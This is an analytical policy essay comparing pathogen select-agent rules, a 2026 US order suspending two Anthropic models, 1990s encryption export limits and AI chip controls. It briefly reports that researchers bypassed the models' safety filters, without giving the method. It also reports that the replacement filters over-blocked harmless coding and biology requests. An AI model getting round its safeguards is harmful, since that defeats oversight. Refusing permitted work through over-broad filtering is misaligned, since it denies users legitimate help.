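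The evidence about laboratories is better, though it is not statistical. For *Historical Case Studies for the Opportunity Cost Analysis*, Berger, DiEuliis and colleagues (2018) interviewed scientists, safety officers and companies affected by the rules. Many laboratories let their registration lapse after a 2005 update, and more gave it up after 2012. Cost was a major reason. Maintaining security equipment cost about as much as buying it, and vetting one person for Tier 1 work could cost over $2,000.

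Public health and veterinary laboratories had particular trouble complying with the rules. They test samples from sick people and animals, often in old buildings with open, shared rooms. A university could move its anthrax work to one room and vet only the few people who used it, but a diagnostic laboratory might have to vet almost all its staff. When such a laboratory withdraws, rules meant to improve security may leave the country less able to recognise an attack or a natural outbreak.

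Other institutions stayed but did less. Several ended or sharply reduced visits by outside scientists, who often came to learn techniques. Some stopped hiring foreigners, because their background checks took much longer and the laboratory had to pay their salaries during the wait. At least one drug company closed some of its select agent laboratories and sent the work to contract laboratories, which included the cost of compliance in their fees. The government usually paid those fees, so part of the biodefence budget was spent on complying with the government's own rules.

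These departures are compatible with the finding that more organisations took part in research, because the two studies looked at different groups. Dias and colleagues counted institutions that published papers when grants were plentiful. The National Academies report that one programme of regional research centres, begun in 2003, involved nearly 500 lead researchers at almost 300 institutions, and that most of those researchers were new to biodefence. Diagnostic laboratories publish less and received little of that money. The capability therefore spread among funded institutions, while some institutions without funding gave it up.

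### Judging protection against rare attacks

The rules are meant to prevent rare attacks, so years without one are weak evidence that the rules work. Suppose, with invented figures, that they cut the annual chance of an attack using a stolen pathogen from 2% to 0.5%. That would be a large improvement, but 20 years without an attack would be likely either way, with a probability of about 67% without the rules (0.98^20) and 90% with them (0.995^20).

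The available records are consistent with effective rules but do not prove that the rules work. Morse cites a review of 727 incident reports from 2004 to 2010. None concerned a theft, and one of 3,412 transfers ended in a confirmed loss. The FBI concluded that a shipping company had destroyed that sample. No comparable records exist from before the rules. In a survey that Morse also cites, 93.4% of investigators agreed that the government should regulate these agents, and they rated the background check the most effective part of the rules.

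The FBI eventually identified the sender of the anthrax letters that prompted the rules as Bruce Ivins, who had been a researcher at the Army's infectious disease institute for 30 years. He died before any trial. A search for criminal convictions is unlikely to stop a respected scientist, so the 2012 rules added continuing assessment of staff. Greenberger warned the US Senate that research on defences might be at least as dangerous as terrorism, because it requires handling the pathogens themselves. On this view, the government undermined its stricter vetting after 2001 by funding many more researchers.

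Outsiders can also get around the rules because nearly all select agents occur in nature, in hospital laboratories or in sick people and animals, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. Anthrax, for example, lives in soil around the world. Controls are therefore most useful for agents that are hard to find elsewhere, such as smallpox. They also apply only within the United States. The Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of High-Containment Biological Laboratories* notes that without international agreement, the country can only partly address the risk of a weapon coming from a laboratory.

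Unlike the United States, Germany passed no new biosecurity law after 2001. It relied on older safety laws, which require scientists to have a licence and suitable education to work with dangerous pathogens. But Germany had experienced only anthrax hoaxes, so the absence of attacks there is no better evidence of whether the rules work than the absence of attacks in the United States.

### Revisions up to 2026

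The government created the Tier 1 category after complaints that uniform rules burdened work on less dangerous agents. The category eased that problem by adding duties for work on the most dangerous agents, and most of the laboratories that Berger and colleagues describe as leaving after 2012 worked with Tier 1 agents or the SARS virus. In 2017 the government began requiring proof that supposedly killed samples were dead, after Defense Department laboratories with all the required approvals had mistakenly sent out anthrax that might still have been alive.

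The government took much longer to ease the rules for less dangerous agents. In December 2024 it removed five agents from the list, including three *Brucella* species, bacteria that mainly infect livestock, according to the Federal Select Agent Program's *Changes to the Select Agent and Toxin List* (2024). The same rules moved the Nipah virus up to Tier 1. CDC's *Possession, Use, and Transfer of Select Agents and Toxins* (2024) postponed other proposed changes, including one about laboratories that discover a select agent they have not registered. *Centers for Disease Control and Prevention Proposes Enhanced Reporting* (2026) describes a notice of 8 September 2026 that invites comments on a form for reporting such discoveries.

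A newer gap in the rules concerns synthetic DNA and RNA. They cover genetic material that can produce a listed virus or an active listed toxin. But *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids* argues that, for pathogens, they cover only whole genomes, not shorter dangerous sequences. Someone might therefore acquire parts of a pathogen without the checks that apply to the whole.

### How far the likeness to AI goes

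Vetted access to AI shares several of these problems. Small organisations struggle most with the paperwork, as they do in the higher tiers of Anthropic's programme, and foreign applicants may wait longest because their records are harder to check. A vetted person can still turn out to be dangerous, and widening access increases the number of people who might.

An approved scientist can work with a culture for months between inspections, but the developer of a hosted AI model can screen every request and cut off a user immediately, so its initial check can be quicker. Customers of a hosted model also don't need the guards, alarms or reinforced rooms that accounted for much of the expense for laboratories. The two- to fivefold increase is therefore a poor forecast of what vetting would cost AI users.

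Officials can count vials of a pathogen, but a complete inventory does not rule out a theft too small to notice, and the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists observes that a tiny sample can grow into tons of culture. Stolen model files pose the same problem, since a thief can copy them and leave the originals in place. Monitoring each request to a model works only as long as the model stays with its developer.

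The pathogen rules also give the people they govern more say than an AI company has to give its users, since the company can change its conditions of access without asking anyone. The government has to publish proposed changes to the pathogen rules and invite comments. In 1996 the American Society for Microbiology asked more than 11,000 of its members for their views on the first draft, and the final version included many of the scientists' suggestions.

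## The US order that cut off two Anthropic models in June 2026

On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department sent Anthropic a private letter forbidding the company to let any foreign national use Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5 without a licence. The department did not publish a proposal or invite comments first, as officials must do to change the pathogen rules. Anthropic could not tell which of its users were foreign, so it switched both models off for every customer, three days after Fable 5 went on sale.

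### From voluntary screening to a compulsory licence

The White House's 2 June executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, required agencies to design a voluntary scheme for checking the hacking abilities of new models before release. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) would use a classified test to decide which models the scheme covered. Developers could then give the government up to 30 days' access before other "trusted partners" saw the model, and could choose those partners with officials. According to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a May draft had allowed up to 90 days, while some in the industry had pushed for 14.

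The order states that nothing in its section on model releases authorises a mandatory licence or clearance. That wording limits only that section, so the Commerce Department kept its powers under other laws and used them ten days later.

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June with the filters described earlier, and gave Mythos 5 to a small number of Glasswing partners. Researchers at Amazon then found a way past some of Fable's filters, and the government learned of their report, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The Commerce Department's letter arrived at 5:21 pm on 12 June. It threatened criminal and civil penalties and did not explain why the restriction was necessary, according to a Bloomberg report carried by News Times, *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) says Anthropic had roughly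 90 minutes to comply.

On 26 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent a second letter. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that it let certain trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos 5 again, but exempted no one from the restriction on Fable 5. Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June. Fable 5 returned to Anthropic's services the next day, with an additional filter, and to other companies' cloud services soon after.

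### How using a model came to count as an export

Under US export law, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign national inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains this "deemed export" rule. It applies to an Indian engineer working in California on a temporary visa, but not to a colleague with permanent residence.

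The department used an "is informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it needs a licence for a particular kind of transaction. The letter cited two powers. One allows temporary controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security. The other allows officials to demand a licence when an item might reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown, a law firm, accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave officials a factual reason to worry about those services using them, but it knows of no precedent for applying these powers to all foreigners worldwide.

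It is also doubtful that using Fable "releases" any technology. Obtaining a model's weights, the numerical parameters it learned in training, would give someone the technology itself, but Fable customers send prompts and receive answers without seeing the weights or the code. In 2009, 2011 and 2014, the bureau that administers export controls advised companies that remote use of software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Those opinions were still on its website in June. Congress was also considering the Remote Access Security Act, which would let the bureau regulate remote access. This suggests that the bill's sponsors thought the bureau lacked that power.

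The government could argue that access to a model leaks technology through distillation, because a foreign laboratory could copy the model's abilities from its answers. *Harvard Law Review* compares this with ordinary software. Customers receive programs as object code, the version a machine runs, and a skilled person can sometimes recover the source code from it, yet the regulations exclude object code from deemed exports. The comparison is a good argument about what the rules mean, but it does not show that distillation is harmless.

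Legion LegalTech, an American customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June, arguing that the department had exceeded its authority. The department lifted the order a week later, which gave the court a reason not to rule on that argument.

### Why Americans lost access too

A ban on certain countries would have been easier to apply than one based on nationality, because an online service can usually estimate a user's location but not their nationality. Anthropic said it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, and many of its customers were companies whose staff shared an account or a tool. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) warned that foreign employees might reach the models through a sales platform, a coding tool or an automated agent without logging in to Claude.

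The penalties also gave Anthropic a reason to block too many people rather than too few. If it wrongly blocked an American, it lost some revenue and goodwill, but if it wrongly admitted a foreigner, it risked prosecution. To use invented figures, if the service had ten million foreign users and a quick check correctly identified 99% of them, it would still let through 100,000 people, each a possible violation. With only an evening's notice, a complete shutdown was the only safe way to comply.

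Pathogen laboratories could exclude particular nationalities without closing because they already knew the identity of everyone who entered. AI developers are moving toward identifying their users too. Since October, Anthropic has required government identification from individuals who apply for looser cybersecurity filters. If such checks spread to ordinary accounts, a future order could cut off only foreigners. American customers would keep their access, but far fewer US voters would then have a reason to object to the order.

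### What customers and defenders lost

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes the order as recalling a model deployed to "hundreds of millions of people". Surely far fewer people had come to rely on it in three days. Customers could also still use Claude Opus 4.8, so their loss was limited to the difference in quality and the work of switching.

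The order created work for companies that had built Claude into their products. Greenberg Traurig advised them to trace every tool that might call the two models, find out which foreign staff could reach those tools, and record when they cut off access. Before moving to another model, they might also need to check their promises to customers and test the replacement. Spencer Fane notes that an 18-day suspension falls between the usual contract terms, which give credits for short outages and a right to cancel after very long ones. The department did not warn or consult these customers.

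The order was meant to improve security, but it also left some defenders with weaker tools. Glasswing members lost Mythos 5 for two weeks, although they presumably kept the older Mythos Preview, since Anthropic said its other models were unaffected. The permission of 26 June covered a set of American organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure. Four days later Anthropic was still negotiating access for the remaining members, including those abroad, so allied countries waited longest.

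When Fable returned, its new filter blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases. Anthropic acknowledged that the filter also stopped more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. *Fable’s Return and Fallout* reports users' complaints about restricted coding and blocked questions in basic biology.

The order explains only the complaints about coding. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) confirms that the broad biology filters dated from the launch. In August the company cut by about 85% the number of biology requests passed to a weaker model, but requests involving virology, toxicology and molecular design still went there, so professional researchers still lacked Fable's full abilities. Restrictions on programmers eased in September. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports 60% fewer mistaken cybersecurity blocks, partly because the company let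 customers search for software flaws, though not write code to exploit them.

The order treated Canadian and Russian researchers alike, and it covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. After 26 June a foreigner could use Mythos 5 only by working for Anthropic or for an employer the government trusted. In his final letter, Lutnick reserved the right to bring back the licence requirement "should circumstances change", as Spencer Fane quotes it, or if Anthropic broke its commitments. A foreign doctoral student planning three years of work around an American model cannot judge how likely that is.

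### The security reason and Anthropic's objection

Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, defended the order before a House committee in July. S&P Global (2026) reports that he would neither confirm nor deny that Amazon's chief executive had complained to the White House. He said the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. He added that this kind of letter did not need approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary licence applications.

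The government had a reasonable concern. Fable and Mythos share an underlying model, so it was mainly the filters that kept the public from using abilities that Anthropic itself considered too dangerous to sell. Officials had a report that the filters had failed and could not immediately know the extent of the failure, so a pause of a few days to find out would have been easy to defend.

A cutoff of eighteen days is harder to justify. Anthropic tested several older and weaker models, including some from other developers, and found that they could identify the same software flaws as Fable had in Amazon's report. Anthropic had an interest in that result, but more than 80 cybersecurity executives signed an open letter that also called the threat overstated. The Commerce Department's testing centre, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), later examined the filters from before and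 after the order. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers agreed that both sets were extraordinarily strong. If so, fixing the original filters may not have required a shutdown.

Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, and wants Congress to write that power into law with a process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". It also objected to the standard the department had apparently applied. No developer can yet make filters that are impossible to bypass, so a rule allowing a recall over a single narrow failure would, in its view, stop almost every new frontier model.

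The demand for a lawful process is the stronger of the two objections, because it holds even if the officials were right about the danger. They stated no threshold that a model had to stay below, and Anthropic had no hearing or appeal. On 18 June, Rep. Liccardo's office asked the Commerce Department who would decide whether access could resume, and whether the department would seek public comment before applying such controls to other developers (*Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). At the July hearing, Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, complained that the administration increasingly made policy through private letters to individual companies.

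A public rule would also have made it harder to use the power for bargaining. In return for having the order lifted, Anthropic committed to detecting and fixing security risks, working with officials on standards for future releases, and reporting malicious activity. Spencer Fane notes that the exact terms remain secret. The path in the June executive order is hard to call entirely voluntary, since Kessler told the committee that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow it.

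*US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) also reports that OpenAI had already limited its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of partners at the government's request. RUSI argues that without a common standard, each company has to negotiate alone, and that Anthropic, which the Pentagon had labelled a supply-chain risk in a separate dispute, was badly placed to refuse anything.

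The order thus moved power from one company to the executive branch without giving customers, courts or other governments more control over either. While in force, it did not bar Anthropic's American employees from using the models, so the gap between the developer and its customers widened.

### National models and second suppliers

The shutdown showed other governments that Washington could remove a leading model from their economies overnight. RUSI connects the shutdown with a wider push for "AI sovereignty", meaning AI that a country can develop or run without depending on foreign companies. It mentions two initiatives announced around the same time. The European Commission presented a technological sovereignty package, with a proposed law to expand computing capacity and a strategy for European open-source tools. In Britain, an industry group including the defence companies BAE Systems,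 Babcock and Thales UK said it would design the country's first "fully sovereign frontier AI model".

These are statements of intent, and the order may not have caused them. The Commission could hardly have prepared a package of that size in days. Other regional projects that RUSI lists predate the order, such as Latam-GPT, a Latin American model that Chile's president announced in February. Budgets, chip contracts or a date for the first training run would be better evidence that a government was paying for independence.

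The Stimson Center thinks countries that fear another cut-off may turn to other suppliers, probably Chinese ones. *Fable's Return and Fallout* says countries have a strong incentive to develop their own leading models or find less restrictive partners. RUSI notes that Singapore's national programme builds on Qwen, a model family from the Chinese company Alibaba, and that Huawei markets the Chinese DeepSeek models in Africa and Latin America. These examples show that alternatives exist, but not that anyone switched because of the June order.

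Whether a national model is worth its price depends mostly on how long a country expects to be cut off. Suppose, with invented figures, that a country's firms gain $10 billion a year from using the best American model instead of the next best one available to them. An 18-day interruption would cost them about $0.5 billion. A national model that costs $2 billion a year would not pay for itself by preventing that loss, even if it were as good as the American one. A six-month interruption would cost $5 billion, and the national model would pay for itself that year if it prevented at least 40% of the loss.

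Having a second supplier is a cheaper way to protect against a cutoff. Spencer Fane advises companies to require their software vendors to show that they can replace a model at short notice, but this doesn't show that companies have done so. A second American supplier would help if the government again singled out one developer, but not if it applied the same control to all of them. An open-weight model already on a customer's computers would keep running in either case.

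Suppliers' promises offer less protection. According to RUSI, after the US announced tariffs in 2025, Microsoft assured Brussels that it would go to court if any government ordered it to suspend its services in Europe. A lawsuit may eventually overturn an order, but customers would still lose the service if their supplier had only 90 minutes to comply.

National programmes could spread AI power across more countries, because more governments would have a model that Washington cannot switch off. But they would also duplicate expensive work, and a model built by a few defence contractors for one government could leave power within that country as concentrated as before.

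### Rules on pre-release review up to December 2026

The administration completed the voluntary testing scheme at the start of August. Stanciuc (2026), in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*, says it covers the hacking capabilities of advanced American models. On 10 September, CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) that the White House had still not published it. Outsiders therefore could not see what the government asked of developers or judge whether it treated them equally.

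On 29 September the administration announced another executive order and an accord with leading AI companies. Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, reports that the vice president praised the administration for preferring to work with these companies rather than regulate them. The signatories promised internal controls, outside auditors and an independent committee to oversee the teams that carry out the checks. iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026), a Czech news report from early December, says they had promised to set up the teams and hire the auditors by the end of the year. President Trump called the accord morally binding.

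Some members of Congress want to go further and require checks before release. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* describes the American AI Security Act, which Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced on 10 November. The bill would require developers to submit the most powerful models to the NSA before release and again after substantial changes. The NSA would examine whether a model could enable serious cyberattacks or help someone make chemical, biological or radiological weapons. Senator Maria Cantwell has proposed banning the sale of such models until an independent audit confirms that they meet federal standards, according to Crowell & Moring's *Proposed AI Governance Framework* (2026).

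| Measure | Compulsory? | Who checks | Time allowed | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive order of 2 June | No | NSA and other agencies | Up to 30 days before partners get access | Scheme completed in August |
| Accord of 29 September | No | Company teams and outside auditors | None stated | Committee to meet by 31 January 2027 |
| American AI Security Act | Yes | NSA | 30 days, with a possible 30 more | In House committees |
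| Cantwell's proposal | Yes | Independent auditors | None stated | Outline for legislation |

The Gottheimer bill would meet several of Anthropic's demands by writing the government's review into law, applying it to every developer of a covered model and setting a deadline. If the government missed the deadline, the developer could release its model, so officials could not block a model by doing nothing. But a dangerous model might then be released unexamined because reviewers were overworked. The bill would check the companies' power, but it would also concentrate knowledge of these systems in the state by giving an intelligence agency early access to every leading model.

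In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin thinks an AI bill could probably get the 60 Senate votes needed to overcome a filibuster. But Trump opposes binding rules, and overriding a veto would take 67 senators and 290 representatives.

Any system of review also needs skilled staff whose findings outsiders can trust. CAISI, since renamed CAISSI, gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart receives. An Associated Press report published by América TeVé, *Expertos de seguridad de IA de EEUU reportan a la Casa Blanca*, says the centre has no permanent director and abruptly stopped publishing its safety reports, which led Congress to start asking questions in August. Two former officials told the AP that the centre had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear the White House could alter or suppress the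 centre's findings to please the industry, while others hope that being closer to the president will bring it more money.

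## Export limits on encryption in the 1990s

Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. In the early 1990s the United States treated strong encryption software as a munition under the law that governs weapons exports. American companies could sell it freely at home but needed a State Department licence to sell it abroad. Most foreign customers could more easily get a version with deliberately weak encryption.

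Officials aimed these limits at foreigners, as they did with the June 2026 order, but many Americans also got weaker products. Some of the damage became known only in 2015 and 2016, about 15 years after the government dropped most of the rules.

### What a 40-bit key means

The National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996) describes the main exemption, which came from a 1992 agreement with the software industry. A mass-market program could be exported under looser rules if it encrypted data with a 40-bit key. The keys used to exchange that key between computers could have at most 512 bits. The council's committee found no analysis behind the choice of 40 bits and thought it was probably a political compromise. Products made only for banking could use encryption of any strength.

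A bit is a 0 or a 1, so each added bit doubles the number of possible keys. A 40-bit key has 2^40 possibilities, about 1.1 trillion. A 128-bit key has 88 more bits, so it has 2^88 (about 3 × 10^26) times as many possibilities.

In January 1996 a student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology broke a 40-bit key in eight days with a single $83,000 graphics computer. Trying every key would have taken the machine about 15 days. The other times in the table are scaled up from that 15-day figure.

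| Key length | Possible keys | Time for the student's computer to try them all |
|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | 1.1 × 10^12 | 15 days |
| 56 bits | 7.2 × 10^16 | About 2,700 years |
| 128 bits | 3.4 × 10^38 | About 10^25 years |

Many computers can share the search, so a government could have broken a 56-bit key far sooner, but no realistic number of machines could search 128-bit keys. The 512-bit keys rely on a different kind of mathematical problem, such as splitting a large number into its prime factors. Attackers can solve these problems without trying every key, so 512 bits is weak for this kind of encryption.

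Damien Doligez, a researcher in France, had broken a 40-bit key before the student did. In the summer of 1995 he decrypted a test order sent to the online shop of Netscape, a browser company, using about 120 workstations and a few larger computers over eight days. He pointed out that many people had access to that much computing power. Amateurs could therefore also break keys that were weak enough for American intelligence agencies to break.

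### How the weak version spread at home

Netscape sold a boxed browser with 128-bit encryption in North America and offered a 40-bit version over the internet, where foreigners could download it. Americans could use either, but far more of them had the weaker version because downloading was more convenient. Microsoft planned to ship its Windows NT 4 operating system worldwide with a 40-bit module. American customers could replace it, but the National Research Council expected that many would not.

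Companies had good commercial reasons to sell one product with weak encryption both at home and abroad. American information technology firms made about half of their sales abroad. Writing a second version cost fairly little, but marketing, supporting and updating it cost much more. The committee concluded that the controls had weakened the encryption in many products sold in the United States. Even the FBI told the committee that export controls might have slowed encryption sales at home.

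The rules could also leave American companies exposed abroad. In one case, intruders copied papers and computer files from a multinational's customer support offices in China. Encrypting the files would have limited the damage, but the site belonged to a Chinese company, so the usual leniency towards American-controlled firms did not easily apply.

Officials told the committee that they approved nearly all licence applications. Companies replied that they often did not apply, because officials had informally warned them to expect a refusal. Both can be true, but an approval rate that omits abandoned products understates the burden. Officials could also refuse a licence for classified reasons, with no independent appeal. Small companies without specialist lawyers were the most likely to leave encryption out altogether, which favoured their larger rivals. Some firms would criticise the system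 only in confidence, because they feared officials would treat their next application less favourably.

### Foreign products

The limits gave foreign companies an opportunity to compete. *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products* (Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues, 1999) identified 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States, 149 more than a survey had found in December 1997. At least 167 of them used strong encryption. The researchers asked for information on mailing lists and searched trade magazines and the web. Americans for Computer Privacy, an advocacy group, paid for part of the work.

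A count of products is weak evidence of displacement because it gives a program with ten customers the same weight as one with a million, and the growth of the internet would have produced new foreign products anyway. In January 1996 the Commerce Department and the NSA had found no general-purpose foreign software with built-in encryption. That matters because most people use encryption only when it is built into other software, such as a browser. Some specialist foreign products were also poor. The National Research Council found a British one that accepted a one-character key, although it did not think American products were more secure on average.

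The German company Brokat is better evidence. According to a 1998 report by a government advisory group, reproduced by Hoffman and colleagues, Brokat had barely existed four years earlier. It entered internet banking by offering stronger encryption than German banks could get in Netscape's or Microsoft's browsers, and it won half of the European market. The American exemption for banking products did not prevent this, presumably because general-purpose browsers did not qualify. Encryption brought in at most 10% of Brokat's revenue, so its American competitors lost much more than encryption sales.

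Nobody could reliably estimate the value of the sales that American companies lost because of the export limits. The National Research Council's committee put the affected market at anywhere from several hundred million dollars a year to many tens of billions. A foreign customer who expected trouble with licences might never invite an American company to bid, and the company would not know that it had lost a sale.

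### The officials' case

Senior intelligence officials accepted that encryption would eventually spread and make foreign messages harder to read, but they wanted to delay this. Licensing also let the government examine new products in detail and influence their design.

There was some evidence that export controls had delayed the use of encryption abroad, and the committee agreed that they had. Much of the traffic that agencies intercepted around the world was unencrypted, and American companies made over half of all information technology sales. But few people used encryption in the United States either, even though no law limited its use there, so lack of interest was probably part of the explanation.

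The limits could do little to expose the best-protected targets, because major powers designed their own encryption and hostile states could pirate American software. The intelligence gain must have come mostly from foreigners who relied on ordinary commercial products. It may have been valuable, but outsiders cannot measure it because they do not know which messages the agencies read thanks to weak keys or what the government did with them.

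The controls could also have undone the gain by pushing buyers to foreign suppliers. Those suppliers had less reason to show their source code to the US government, which would have had less influence over their sales. If the controls helped them grow, the agencies could eventually know less about the world's encryption than they would have under milder rules.

### Relaxation, 1996–2000

In 1996 the National Research Council recommended that the government gradually relax the controls but not eliminate them. It wanted companies to be allowed to export products using the Data Encryption Standard, which has a 56-bit key. Later that year the Clinton administration moved control of non-military encryption exports to the Commerce Department. According to the Federalist Society's *Encryption Technology*, companies could then export 56-bit software if they submitted a plan to develop products with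 recovery features, which let someone other than the user recover the data. The advisory group said this emphasis on recovery damaged trust in American products, as foreign governments and competitors told customers that all such products contained a back door.

The limits were also becoming harder to defend in court. In 1994 officials ruled that a textbook containing complete encryption programs could be exported without a licence, but that the same programs on a diskette needed one. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student who wanted to publish an encryption program, sued the following year. In April 1996 a federal judge refused to dismiss his case and held that source code counts as speech under the First Amendment.

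Some members of Congress wanted to tie export limits to foreign competition. The PROTECT Act, which its sponsor described at a U.S. Senate hearing in 1999, would have allowed American companies to export strong encryption whenever foreign products were equally strong. The Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls* records that the bill passed the Senate Commerce Committee but went no further.

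The administration relaxed the rules itself, announcing a new policy in September 1999 and publishing the regulations on 14 January 2000. The Bureau of Export Administration's *2001 Foreign Policy Report* (2001) lists the remaining controls: a review of products before sale, reports after export, and licences that let officials examine sales of strong encryption to foreign governments, armed forces and "nations of concern".

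### Weaknesses found in 2015 and 2016

When a browser opens a secure connection, it first agrees with the website's server on a form of encryption that both support. In the 1990s, designers added weak export modes to the protocols for these connections. The 40-bit export mode in SSLv2, an early protocol, used a 128-bit key but sent 88 of the bits unencrypted.

After 2000 hardly anyone needed these modes, but many servers still supported them. Removing an old mode may cut off a customer with old software, while leaving it in place seems harmless. Mail servers kept more of them than websites did, because mail server operators often assumed weak encryption was better than none.

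Researchers disclosed FREAK, the first of three related weaknesses, on 3 March 2015. A mistake in several widely used programs let an attacker who could intercept a connection make a browser accept a 512-bit export key that it had not requested. The disclosure came less than two weeks before an online election in Australia, and *The New South Wales iVote System* (2015) reports that a server used in the election supported the weak keys.

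The second, Logjam, followed in May. *Imperfect Forward Secrecy* (Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues, 2015) showed that an attacker could also force a connection into a different 512-bit mode. This flaw was in the protocol, so it affected all modern browsers. Servers tended to share the same published number for this mode, and 82% of the exposed servers used one particular number. After a week of computation on that number, the researchers could break each connection that used it in about a minute.

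The DROWN attack, which became public in March 2016, affected people whose own software had never used an export mode. Aviram, Schinzel and colleagues (2016) found in *DROWN* that a server still accepting SSLv2 could help an attacker decrypt modern connections protected by the same key. They recorded about 1,000 connections and decrypted one in under eight hours, using $440 of rented computing. Weak export keys had mainly helped intelligence agencies with large computers in the early 1990s, but by 2016 a petty criminal could have afforded the attack.

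Both teams scanned the internet to find out how many servers were exposed. In January and February 2016, Aviram and colleagues used a program called ZMap to contact machines across all of IPv4, the older of the internet's two address systems. They checked eight ports, the numbered channels on which a machine offers services such as web pages and email. They attempted one modern connection and two SSLv2 connections on each open port, then looked for servers that shared a key. Only 17% of secure web servers accepted SSLv2 themselves, but key sharing raised the exposed share to 33%.

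| Servers | Exposed to Logjam, 2015 | Exposed to DROWN, 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Secure sites among the million most popular domains | 8.4% | 25% |
| Secure sites with certificates that browsers trust | 3.4% | 22% |
| Mail servers (SMTP, standard port) | 14.8% | 50% |
| All secure web servers | No figure | 33% |

The two columns concern different weaknesses, so they do not show a trend. They also count servers on which an attack could have worked, not attacks that took place. In a separate scan, *No Need for Black Chambers* (2015) found more than a million mail servers that used 512-bit export keys, which supports the finding that mail servers were badly affected.

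Each attack also needed a design flaw, a programming mistake or careless reuse of keys, so the export rules were not the only cause. Server operators had also had 15 years to remove the old modes. Some had switched them off, but a fault in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, let attackers select export modes anyway. A faster version of DROWN, to which 26% of secure web servers were exposed, relied on another OpenSSL fault. But FREAK and Logjam would have had nothing to exploit if the rules had not led designers to create export modes. Ruhr University Bochum (2016), where some of the DROWN researchers worked, called that weakness a "shameful leftover" of the rules.

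Repairs were quick once the attacks were public. OpenSSL's developers made it impossible to set up a server vulnerable to DROWN, and browser makers began to reject short keys. *Mind the Gap* (2026), a study of web encryption, still checks for the old modes.

### Encryption and hosted AI models

Limits on foreign access to AI models can also hurt people at home. Under the encryption limits of the 1990s, companies sold the weak version of their products to everyone, and in June 2026 Anthropic switched its models off for everyone. Both times, officials made decisions about individual companies without giving full reasons, and a company that needed their approval again had reason not to complain publicly.

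Security also depends on the weakest point in both cases. The National Research Council warned that a thief who wanted an American company's secrets would look for them wherever the encryption was weakest, which might be abroad. Likewise, American companies use software that foreigners maintain, and if those maintainers cannot use the best models to find flaws, the flaws remain in American systems too.

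Encryption was harder to contain than a hosted AI model. A program taken abroad could be copied any number of times, and the mathematics could travel in a letter or in someone's head, so export limits could only slow the spread of encryption that was already available. A hosted model stays with its developer, who can switch it off within hours of an order. Open-weight models are closer to encryption because they can also be copied.

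Foreign substitutes may also take longer to appear for frontier models than they did for encryption. A small team could write a good encryption program, but training a frontier model takes large numbers of expensive chips. Because there are fewer alternatives, a cutoff is more effective and also more harmful to those who lose access.

A hosted model is less likely to leave behind anything like the export modes. Its developer can change the filters for every user at once, so old settings do not remain on millions of servers that nobody has updated. That protection would disappear if developers sold weaker models for foreign customers to install on their own machines. Even with a hosted model, a cutoff can have lasting effects, since a flaw that a foreign maintainer fails to find during the weeks without access may stay in the software for years.

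## US export controls on AI chips

A frontier model needs thousands of advanced chips working together, in data centres that can draw well over 100 megawatts, enough for about 80,000 homes. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025) point out in *Distributed and Decentralised Training* that such sites are easy to detect and belong to few owners. Chips are also easier to stop at a border than encryption software, which anyone could copy. Nvidia sells most AI chips and TSMC makes most of the advanced ones, so the US government can influence much of the world's supply through a few companies. Its rules also apply to foreign manufacturers that use American technology.

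Washington uses this position mainly to slow China's AI industry, which is in second place, rather than to spread AI power more widely. This corresponds to the row in the earlier table where actor B is cut. But the controls also hurt American suppliers, Asian data centres and customers with no connection to China.

### Four years of changing rules

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export control office, issued the first rule on 7 October 2022. The rule restricted sales of advanced chips, supercomputers and chipmaking equipment, mainly to China, according to Mondaq's *US Government Revises Comprehensive Export Controls On Semiconductors And Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* (2023).

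| Date | Change | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Licences for advanced chips, supercomputers and chipmaking equipment going to China | Tighter |
| October 2023 | New performance test for chips; licences for 43 countries | Tighter |
| December 2024 | More controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, including some made abroad | Tighter |
| January 2025 | AI Diffusion Rule, with licences worldwide | Never enforced |
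| January 2026 | Case-by-case review of some chip sales to China | Looser |
| November 2026 | Licences for chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, and for five more countries | Tighter |

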